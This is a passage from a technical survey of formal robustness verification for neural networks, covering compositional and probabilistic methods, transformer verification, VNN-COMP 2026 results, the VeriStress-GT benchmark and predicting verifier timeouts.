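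Training networks for certification still lowers their ordinary accuracy substantially. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark by Yuhao Mao and colleagues, retuned the main methods under equal conditions. On CIFAR-10, the standard set of small colour photographs, MTL-IBP reached roughly 79% ordinary accuracy and 64% certified accuracy when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255. At 8/255, it reached about 54% and 35%. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly.

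Exact verification is as rigorous for a retrained network as for any other, but the resulting proofs don't apply to the original network. Neither do proofs about a pruned copy. Extending a proof to the original would require bounding the difference between the two networks over the whole perturbation set, which is another verification query.

### Replacing pixels with a few parameters

If a change in lighting alters only an image's brightness, every pixel moves by the same amount b, and the perturbation set is a line segment instead of a box. A verifier can add a linear layer in front of the network to turn b into an image. The query then has only one perturbed input (k = 1), however many pixels the image contains.

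Suppose a first-layer neuron has 80 inputs, 50 with weight 0.1 and 30 with weight −0.1. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.5, the neuron's input can change by up to 4.0. If all pixels must change by the same amount, most of the changes cancel and the neuron's input can change by at most 1.0. In the 40-neuron layer used earlier to show the effect of k, this reduces the number of unstable neurons from 39 to 9. The shared change is also a single parameter, so the layer can divide its range into at most 41 regions.

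The verifier gets this benefit only if it represents the pixels as changing together. The smallest box containing the brightness segment is the full pixel box, so a tool that starts from a separate interval for each pixel gets 4.0 again.

Rotation is harder because its path through pixel space is curved. Rotating the point (1, 0) by an angle θ moves it to (cos θ, sin θ), so a quarter turn traces an arc whose smallest enclosing box is the whole unit square. If the verifier divides the angle into ten equal parts and boxes each piece of the arc separately, the boxes together cover about 8% of the square. Because the angle is a single parameter, this gives ten subproblems, whereas dividing each of k independent pixel intervals into ten parts gives 10ᵏ.

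If one of these parts is too wide, it fails verification and wastes a run, while very narrow parts require too many runs. VeeP, which Anan Kabaha and Dana Drachsler-Cohen published in 2022, passes one part at a time to an existing verifier, fits a curve to the results so far, and predicts which width will verify the most of the range per minute. They tested it on changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, with networks for digits, clothing and photographs. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP verified on average 96% of the maximally certifiable neighbourhoods (the largest ranges that can be certified) and took 29 minutes. Earlier ways of splitting verified 73% and took 58 minutes.

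Some changes, such as a different pose or a new hairstyle, have no simple formula. For these, researchers use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers (its latent variables) into an image. Verifying the generative model and the classifier as one network reduces k from thousands of pixels to perhaps a few dozen latent variables. But the combined network is larger, and the generative model's unstable neurons add to the search.

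The proof then covers only the images that the chosen parameters can produce. Changing brightness alone traces a line segment in pixel space, so the proof leaves out brighter images with a little sensor noise, which every real photograph has. Separate proofs for brightness and rotation don't cover changes to both at once, just as proofs for single features don't cover joint perturbations. Putting a small box of noise around each point of the segment includes the missing images, but it also means that thousands of features are perturbed again.

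The mismatch can be worse for text. Language models turn words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and verifiers perturb those numbers. *NLP verification*, a study of robustness proofs for text classifiers, uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of embeddings and the sentences it is meant to represent. A region may contain no sentence other than the original, or it may contain sentences with a different meaning.

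### Cutting the network into parts

Suppose a network has 40 unstable neurons, half in its first part and half in its second. An exhaustive check of the whole network covers up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Checking the parts separately covers 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, or about two million. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which software engineers have used since the 1980s, is attractive because it allows these separate checks. If all inputs in A lead the first part to outputs in I, and all inputs in I lead the second part to outputs in G, then the whole network takes A into G.

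*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed the rule for systems with a neural network as one of several components, and identified choosing suitable assumptions as the main challenge. Choosing I is likewise the main challenge inside a network, where I must contain everything the first part can produce but be small enough for the second part to pass verification.

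Hai Duong and colleagues automated this choice in CoVeNN, described in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025). CoVeNN uses an existing verifier for each part and boxes for the assumptions:

1. Compute guaranteed but loose limits for the neurons at the cut.
2. Try to prove the property for the last part from those limits.
3. If that fails, search for the extreme values that actually occur at the cut, and guess a box between these and the loose limits.
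4. Ask the verifier to prove the guess. If it fails, loosen each limit by the amount that the verifier reports.
5. Try the last part again, and repeat for up to four rounds.

In the worked example, the loose limits for two neurons at the cut are [−5, 5] and [−10, 10], and the values found by search span [−2, 2] and [−4, 4]. CoVeNN tries [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. The verifier can't prove that the first neuron stays above −3, but the failed attempt still gives a useful limit of −4, because the verifier can prove that the neuron falls below −3 by no more than 1. The corrected box, [−4, 4] and [−7, 7], is small enough to prove the property for the second part of the network.

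Duong and colleagues generated 20 robustness properties for each of seven networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The VAE networks compress and reconstruct images, and the ResNets classify them. The table gives the number of properties proved. CoVeNN used NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, loose limits only | CoVeNN |
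|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 |

Thirteen proofs for a network with 110 layers and a million neurons is impressive. The comparison somewhat favours CoVeNN, because the tools working alone often ran out of graphics memory before search time became a limit. Duong and colleagues also didn't tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would, and some of its optimisations don't support a layer type that the VAE networks use. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, CoVeNN proved 59 properties.

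CoVeNN is incomplete: it returns only "proved" or "unknown", never a counterexample. More time wouldn't always help, because a box at the cut treats the neurons there as independent. If we cut the small network from the hand-worked example at the start just after its three ReLUs, the limits on those neurons are already exact, so refinement can't tighten them. The box they form still allows a margin of −1.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. The cut also replaces the original k with the number of neurons at the cut, because they all count as jointly perturbed features for the next part of the network.

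### Bounds that may answer "unknown"

Incomplete verifiers compute one set of bounds and stop. They give up only the guarantee of an answer, and under a time limit they can prove more than exact verifiers. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) ran the latest version of the NNV verifier on 40 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 900 seconds each. Its exact mode proved 17, found 6 counterexamples and timed out on 17, averaging 58 seconds per query on one property and 84 on the other. Its approximate mode proved 19 and also found 6 counterexamples, in under a second on average. The exact mode would have done better with unlimited time. Bounds can also be too loose to prove anything. A MathWorks tool restricted to interval bounds on these queries finished in less than a tenth of a second and proved none.

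Another approach computes the smallest margin only to within a tolerance ε. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) combines β-CROWN's lower bounds with upper bounds from a search over an exact encoding of the network. The encoding writes the input of each unstable ReLU as p − q and its output as p, with neither number negative and p·q = 0. Every solution therefore corresponds to an actual input of the network, up to numerical tolerance, so its margin is an upper bound on the minimum. Branch and bound narrows the gap between the two bounds until it is at most ε.

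If the lower bound is positive, the property holds, and if the upper bound is negative, the search has found a counterexample. If zero lies between them, the user learns that the smallest margin is within ε of zero but not whether the property holds. The tolerance doesn't remove the worst-case hardness, because in the clique construction described earlier, knowing the largest output to within less than 1 is enough to solve the clique problem.

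### Randomized smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter avoided the network's internals altogether in 2019. They build a new classifier g from the network f. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature and returns the class that f outputs most often. If f outputs that class with probability p above one half, then g gives the same class everywhere within Euclidean distance

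R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. The formula holds for any f at all, because a small shift of x moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and p can't change much when most of the cloud stays where it was.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, p is above 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 3.8σ. With probability at least 99.9% over the random samples, g then assigns one class to every input within distance R of x, including any an attacker would choose. The guarantee can fail only if the samples were unrepresentative. However, it applies only to g and not to f, and each prediction by g requires many runs of the network.

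On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct at a radius of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. No exact verifier had produced a comparable result for networks of that size. The certified region is a ball, however, and most exact queries use boxes. A box in which k features may each move by ε fits inside a ball of radius R only if ε√k is at most R. With R = 0.5, a hundred features may each move by up to 0.05. If all 150,528 values in a photograph may move, the limit is 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file. Sampling avoids the exponential growth in running time, but the box it certifies shrinks as k grows.

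### Conformal guarantees

NNV now has a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for its exact analysis. It draws random inputs from the perturbation set and fits a simpler model to the network's outputs. It then measures the simpler model's error on a fresh batch of inputs, called the calibration set, and widens the model's output set accordingly. If the widened set contains no forbidden output, NNV reports that the property holds.

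Tumlin and colleagues guarantee, with at least 99.9% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, that the output of a new random input falls inside the output set with probability at least 99.9%. They point out that the output set may omit the outputs of some inputs. They use 9,230 calibration samples for each property, the smallest number that suffices if the output set leaves out the worst sample. On TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in photographs, three properties took between 111 and 132 seconds each. The time needed depends on how long the network takes to run, and the number of unstable neurons doesn't affect it.

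The margin from the opening section shows how such a statement differs from a proof. With k features, each between −1 and 1, it becomes

m = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + … + xₖ − k + 1)

The margin is 0.5 almost everywhere in the box. It is negative only in one corner, where all k features are close to 1, and that corner takes up (¼)ᵏ/k! of the volume.

| k | Share of the box that breaks the property | Chance that 9,230 random inputs all miss it |
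|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | practically zero |
| 3 | 0.26% | practically zero |
| 4 | 0.016% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.00000000003% | practically 100% |

When k is 4 or more, at least 99.9% of inputs satisfy the property, but it does not hold for all of them. An exact verifier has only one ReLU to split, whatever k is, and immediately finds the counterexample with every feature at 1. A gradient-based search that starts from the centre of the box has no gradient to follow, because the ReLU is off there and the margin is flat. Real networks may behave differently, but a failure that needs several features at extreme values together always becomes rarer under random sampling as k grows.

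### Transformers and GPT-type models

Language models such as GPT are transformers, which represent a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). In an attention head, each token produces a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) names the query-key products as one reason transformers are so hard to verify.

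*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that an algorithm can find an attention head's exact worst case over boxes in polynomial time if the query is fixed, because the scores are then linear in the keys. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens, and the softmax, which many had blamed, is not the cause. The exact worst case is tractable even with a varying query if the attacker may only swap tokens from a given list.

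Ataei's own certificate is incomplete, but its error has a known limit that shrinks roughly with the square of the perturbation radius. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, the certificate was tighter than CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. These bounds cover single heads, with the perturbation applied directly to each head's inputs. A bound on the whole model would have to account for 12 blocks of 12 heads each, and the other layers between them.

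Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, attempted to analyze the whole of GPT-2 small with all tokens perturbed together. They represent sets by polynomials, which keep the product of query and key exact, and replace the stack of blocks with a linear approximation at the unperturbed input plus an error term. The error limits are provable for the first layer. There, two heads that earlier researchers had given the same role, spotting a repeated name, behave very differently under perturbation, a difference that ordinary inspection misses. At a radius of 0.0005, one head provably keeps its main target in all 60 test sentences, while the other provably does so in only one.

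Results for the full depth of the model are less well supported, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the error term for the deeper layers from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of two. They still call all their results sound. In 450 trials, no search found a counterexample to a certificate, which is good evidence but not proof. The paper also gives a provable limit on the error term, but in a four-layer test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, so certificates that rely on it would hold only for far smaller perturbations. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method took about 2,700 seconds per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%.

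The perturbation radius is also only 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The set therefore contains the original sentence but no other text a user could type.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from real substitutions instead. For each token, they take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms. Their verifier then bounds how far one layer of the model can differ from an interpretable stand-in, a simpler network trained to explain that layer. It produced bounds for all five model families they studied, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B, which has more than two billion parameters. For GPT-2, training the stand-in on guaranteed bounds reduced the proved bound on this difference by about 90%.

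Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Ladner and Althoff build the input regions for the deeper layers from internal states they have observed, and have not proved that every allowed sentence stays inside them. To join the layers into one proof, the outputs of each block would have to fit inside the input region of the next, as in CoVeNN. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the input region is still about five times too small. The model is also not always robust enough to certify, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases.

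### Proofs or probabilities for large networks

Supporters of weaker guarantees can argue that there is no alternative. An exact analysis that times out doesn't establish whether a property holds, while two minutes of sampling gives a precise result for an object detector on which exact analysis can't finish. The hardness results suggest that this won't change in general, and for attention they apply even to a single head and two tokens. Sampling also works on models whose weights are secret. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses only samples to test, with a stated confidence, whether a language model's outputs are close to those of a simple automaton that existing tools can check. A statement about how often a model fails on real sentences may also be more useful to its users than a proof about a region containing only one sentence.

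One good argument for requiring exact proofs when failures must be rare is the number of samples that testing would need. Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Showing a failure rate a million times lower takes about a million times as many samples, so NNV's 9,230 samples would become more than nine billion. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to bound rare unsafe outputs with fewer samples, and notes that earlier estimates of this kind came with no guarantee of their accuracy.

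The other argument is that an attacker doesn't draw inputs from the distribution the probability refers to. If one input in a million makes a model fail, an attacker who finds it can send it every time. This objection applies to conformal guarantees but not to randomized smoothing, whose guarantee covers every input in the ball.

This second argument seems decisive wherever someone gains from a failure. But it doesn't make exact proofs possible for GPT-2, so a developer who needs one has to choose a network small enough to verify exactly. The designers of ACAS Xu could do that because 300 ReLUs were enough to replace their table, but nobody knows how to build a useful language model that small.

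## What competitions and stress tests show about timeouts, from 2020

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, is the best public record of which networks exact verifiers can handle. Verification researchers founded it in 2020 to compare their tools on the same queries. Its results give a rough idea of how often a good tool times out, but they depend heavily on which queries people submit.

### How the competition works

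Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related queries with a time limit for each. As a guideline, the limits in one benchmark total at most six hours, but in 2026 two benchmarks went well over this, one of them to 15 hours. The limits in the main track averaged 141 seconds per query and ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to 20 minutes for the image classifier VGG16.

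The organisers run every tool themselves on rented cloud machines. Ladner and colleagues list three types of machine that cost about the same, one with 64 processor cores and no GPU and two with fewer cores and a GPU. Each team picks one type and chooses its tool's settings.

On each benchmark, the organisers add up a tool's points (10 for a correct answer, minus 150 for a wrong one) and rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. The final score is the sum of these rescaled scores, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. For most queries nobody knows the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it.

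The teams also vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks supported by at least half of the teams form the regular track, and the rest form a smaller extended track.

### From 2020 to 2026

The rules have become stricter. Common file formats for networks and queries arrived in 2021. The organisers raised the penalty for wrong answers after 2022 and dropped the speed bonus in 2025.

The benchmarks have become more varied. ACAS Xu is still used, but VGG16 was added in 2022, small vision transformers and an object detector in 2023, and sentence classifiers in 2024. In 2026 four benchmarks used queries written only in the new version of the query language, which can describe several networks at once.

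The winning method has changed much less. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021 by running bound propagation and branch-and-bound on a GPU, and other teams have moved towards the same design. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools, four of which ran on a machine with a GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools did.

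### The 2026 results

The table shows the four most successful tools in the regular track, along with SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a problem.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total | Share of 3,373 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
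| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46.0% |

The totals of 3,164 queries for α,β-CROWN and 3,108 for Vibecheck cover only the regular track, which had 3,373 of the competition's 3,618 queries. The separate results for that track's 24 benchmarks add up to exactly these totals, although the organisers' list of participants credits Vibecheck with 25 benchmarks. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 245 queries and Vibecheck settled 232. Across both tracks, α,β-CROWN settled 94.2% of queries and Vibecheck 92.3%.

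Vibecheck came second even though it was a new tool. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It combines many known methods, including bound propagation with tuned slopes, a MILP encoding and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers think the branch and bound may contain something new. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers. nnenum, an older tool from the same university that runs without a GPU, settled 1,378 queries.

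An AI agent can evidently reproduce years of verification engineering very quickly. But the queries that Vibecheck left open were mostly in the same benchmarks as those α,β-CROWN left open. Five benchmarks contain 190 of the 209 regular-track queries that α,β-CROWN left open, and 208 of the 265 that Vibecheck left open. This suggests that the queries stayed open more because they are hard than because of how the verifiers were programmed.

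| Benchmark | Time limit | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 s | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| Digits and photographs (CORA) | 30 s | 180 | 152 | 152 | 150 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 100 s | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
| Certified training | 360 s | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 |

### Why 94% does not mean that exact verification scales

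A benchmark can't rank tools if they all time out on it, so designers often make the networks easier to verify. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, made its vision transformers shallow and narrow because larger ones are hard to verify. They have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, roughly 1,700 times fewer than GPT-2 small. The same team replaced the main part of the object detector with a much smaller network and kept only two of the four CIFAR-100 networks from 2022.

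Some perturbations are also tiny. In MetaRoom, a robot vision benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 queries.

One easy benchmark makes up almost a third of the regular track. It has 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers with only 128 ReLUs each, and both leading tools settled every query. Without this benchmark, the share of queries that α,β-CROWN settled falls to 90.9%.

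More than a third of α,β-CROWN's answers are counterexamples, which can often be found without an exhaustive search. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On the traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, but no tool proved any property. The networks in that benchmark have up to 1.8 million parameters, most of them restricted to +1 or −1.

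Other choices lower the share. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed images that plain CROWN could prove robust. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. The tool that settled 123 of the remaining 200 would therefore settle a larger share of ordinary test images. Since some choices raise the share and others lower it, 94% isn't an estimate of how often verification succeeds on any natural set of queries. The organisers list benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year as an idea for the future.

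### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. The organisers also counted a correct claim of a violation as wrong if the tool gave no valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool by a single developer, had the most wrong answers, 955, which its author blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. The penalties reduced its score there to zero, although it had answered 963 queries correctly. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have gained about 89 points and narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place. nnenum gave 58 wrong answers, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each.

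α,β-CROWN made its only mistake on a benchmark that its own team had designed to catch such errors. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that are deliberately hard for the usual gradient-based attacks to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT seven.

The scoring can miss wrong proofs when the true answer is unknown. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, got credit for proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT settled only 49 of 200 queries. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most of the queries with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "holds" would probably have done just as well on it. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, so ACT's result is weak evidence that transformers can be verified reliably.

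A tool can correctly report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox samples the inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the allowed range. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, but SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them, including those for every true property in two benchmarks.

Rounding can let two opposite answers count as correct. In a benchmark of 50 queries about cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the organisers must have accepted both answers to at least one query. The rules allow this when a counterexample violates the property only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is applied. In the long term, the organisers want tools to submit proofs that a separate program can check.

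### Timeouts in networks trained for certification

Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark on certified training comes from a much larger experiment, whose results are more informative about timeouts than the competition's totals. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes adversarial and provable losses. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

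| Images and radius | Width | Timeouts | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Narrow | 658 (6.58%) | 66.04% | 83.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 1,433 (14.33%) | 60.28% | 85.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Narrow | 134 (1.34%) | 35.49% | 57.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 132 (1.32%) | 34.60% | 57.74% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Narrow | 236 (2.36%) | 27.81% | 41.21% |
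| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 401 (4.01%) | 28.35% | 41.89% |
| All six networks | | 2,994 of 60,000 (4.99%) | | |

The timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing time. The percentages understate how often the search times out, because they include misclassified images, which need no search. Among the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, the search timed out on 7.9% for the narrow network and 16.8% for the wide one.

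For the competition, Kaulen picked ten images per network, including three on which verification had timed out and three on which it had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled only 63% of the 60 queries because this selection is much harder than the full test set.

Network size was a poor predictor of timeouts. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, raised them by 70% for TinyImageNet, and made no difference for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks trained for 8/255 also had far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, even though a larger radius usually makes a given network harder to verify.

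The likely reason is that MTL-IBP usually puts much more weight on the provable loss when training for a large radius, which keeps most neurons stable in both narrow and wide networks. When training for a small radius, it puts little weight on that loss, so a wide network can use its extra neurons to gain accuracy even if many of them are unstable. The accuracies fit this explanation, since widening raised ordinary accuracy by 1.8 percentage points at 2/255 and only about half a point at 8/255. Counting the unstable neurons in all six networks would be a good test of this.

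Network size predicts whether a verifier can settle a query even less reliably when the architectures differ. α,β-CROWN settled every query about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% of queries about vision transformers with 70,000 parameters.

### VeriStress-GT

Competition queries differ in many ways at once and usually have no known answer. VeriStress-GT, which Troxell and colleagues released in May 2026, addresses both problems. It has nine recipes for building queries in which the property is true, each with settings that make the proof gradually harder. Four of them show the idea:

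- **Exact radius.** For a small trained network, a MILP solver computes the smallest perturbation r that changes the class. Any query with ε below r is true, and it gets harder as ε approaches r.
- **Opposed pairs.** With x measured from x₀, two ReLUs receive w·x + γ and −w·x + γ. These inputs always add up to 2γ, so at least one of them is γ or more. The correct class scores the larger output of each pair, minimised over all pairs, while every other class scores zero. The margin is therefore never below γ. But if γ is smaller than ε·Σ|wᵢ|, both ReLUs are unstable, and a relaxation that treats them separately allows both to be off.
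- **Corners.** The score of each wrong class is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, minus a constant. Such a sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. Checking the corners shows how large the constant has to be.
- **Contraction.** Each convolutional layer shrinks the largest difference between two inputs to at most λ times its size, where λ is below 1. After D layers, a perturbation of ε is no larger than λᴰ·ε, and the margin only has to exceed its remaining effect.

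Other recipes cover attention and networks that compute polynomials. The answers to the 22 polynomial queries are less certain than some of the others. For each one, Troxell and colleagues searched the box from 50 starting points for a point where the class changes and kept the query if they found none, which is good evidence that the class stays the same throughout the box but doesn't prove it.

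Five verifiers ran on 225 queries, with a limit of 600 seconds each. All runs used a 32-core server without GPU acceleration, which probably slowed α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT the most.

| Verifier | Proved | False counterexample | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
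| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Many of the failures were due to missing features. Marabou and nnenum, for example, couldn't read the attention networks. Among the tools that could read the queries, the ranking depends on how the queries were built. PyRAT proved all 14 opposed-pair queries, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two. On the exact-radius queries, NeuralSAT proved 27 of 31, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT proved 19 each. Many of the false counterexamples came from rounding. With ε set to 99.9% of the exact radius, several tools reported violations that don't exist.

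### Measuring what makes a query hard

Troxell and colleagues also propose five measures of difficulty that don't require running a verifier. They sample points in the perturbation set and compute the margin m and its gradient g, the rate at which m changes with each feature. The small constant η prevents division by zero.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the hand-worked network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin, M | min m(xᵢ) | about 0.5 |
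| Relative gap of interval arithmetic, G | (M − L)/(\|M\| + η), where L is the interval lower bound | 4 |
| Unstable fraction, U | unstable neurons/all neurons | 2/3 |
| Local complexity, A | ln(number of different gradients) | ln 2 ≈ 0.7 |
| Effective gradient dimension, d | average of (Σ\|gᵢ\|)²/(Σgᵢ² + η) | about 1.3 |

The last column applies the formulas to the network from the opening section, which has three ReLUs and two inputs. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −1.5, but the true minimum is 0.5, so the gap is 2, or four times the margin. The network has three linear regions but only two different gradients, (1, 0) and (2, 1). For A, the method first rescales the gradients and rounds them to a grid so tiny differences don't count.

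The effective dimension d is close to 1 if the margin depends on a single feature and equals r if it depends equally on r features. The gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1) give d = 1 and d = 1.8. The second gradient applies in three eighths of the box, so the average of d over uniform samples is 1.3. d can be much smaller than k, because a feature that may change doesn't necessarily affect the margin.

The most important result for predicting timeouts is that the unstable fraction has little effect on how often verifiers time out when d is small. This fits the earlier count of regions, which stays low when only a few features can switch the neurons. A query with a small d may behave like one with a small k, even if thousands of features can change.

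The result is an empirical pattern, not a theorem. Most of the queries are artificial, and some recipes vary several measures together. In the opposed-pair queries, for instance, G, U and d all rise with difficulty. A small d doesn't guarantee an easy proof. The corner queries have a d of almost zero and no variation in the gradient, yet verifiers slow down or time out on them as G grows.

The measures help explain particular failures in older benchmarks. In a set of 90 queries about digit classifiers, 16 have a G above 200,000, far higher than the others, so their interval bounds are practically useless. In a set about small convolutional networks, seven queries have a d above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove any one of them. Troxell and colleagues also considered the numbers of parameters and layers as measures, but rejected both.

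A smaller experiment changed one property of a query at a time, which competition benchmarks rarely do. It ran α,β-CROWN on polynomial networks with one hidden layer, with five queries per setting and a 300-second limit. Raising the number of perturbed features from 50 to 300 made no clear difference, with average times between 7.9 and 9.1 seconds, and neither did raising the number of hidden neurons from 50 to 500. When the degree of the polynomial rose from 16 to 22, three of the five queries timed out. Moving the perturbation set closer to a point where the class changes, from a distance of 0.005 to 0.0001, caused four timeouts. These networks contain no ReLUs, so the result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers, but it does show that perturbing more features can add almost no time when the bounds are already good enough to settle the query.

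### Stopping hopeless runs early

Every timeout uses up the full time limit, so recognising hopeless runs early would save time. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained classifiers to do this. Every ten seconds, a classifier predicts from the state of the search whether the run will finish within 600 seconds. If the classifier is at least 99% confident that it won't, the method stops the run and returns "unknown".

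Each classifier is a random forest that combines the votes of 200 decision trees. Some inputs are fixed at the start, such as the first bound on the margin, the result of an initial attack and the number of unstable neurons. Others change during the run, such as the number of subproblems, the share already proved and the current lower bound.

Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of three branch-and-bound verifiers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, with up to 11 benchmarks each. It cut running time by 64% on average. Among runs that lasted longer than ten seconds, it caught 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have finished. With α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, the total time fell from 24.7 hours to 4.9, and the number of settled queries fell from 361 to 360. Lowering the required confidence to 50% reduced the time to one hour but lost 18 answers.

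The savings don't include the time needed to train the classifiers. Each combination of verifier and benchmark needs its own classifiers, trained on runs that continued to the full time limit, so the method saves time overall only if many similar queries follow.

The recorded runs also show that extra time can help very little. In one benchmark of 500 queries, each verifier settled only 11 to 15 (at most 3%) between ten seconds and the ten-minute limit, and more than 300 timed out. For α,β-CROWN, the number of subproblems and the current lower bound were among the best predictors of a timeout. The number of unstable neurons, which limits the depth of the search tree, was a weak predictor, probably because no run came close to exploring the whole tree.

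### How timeouts distort reported robustness

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust. If the verifier times out on an image, that image normally counts as a failure, even though the network may be robust there. The published figure is therefore a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and the gap between the two is largest for the networks that are hardest to verify.

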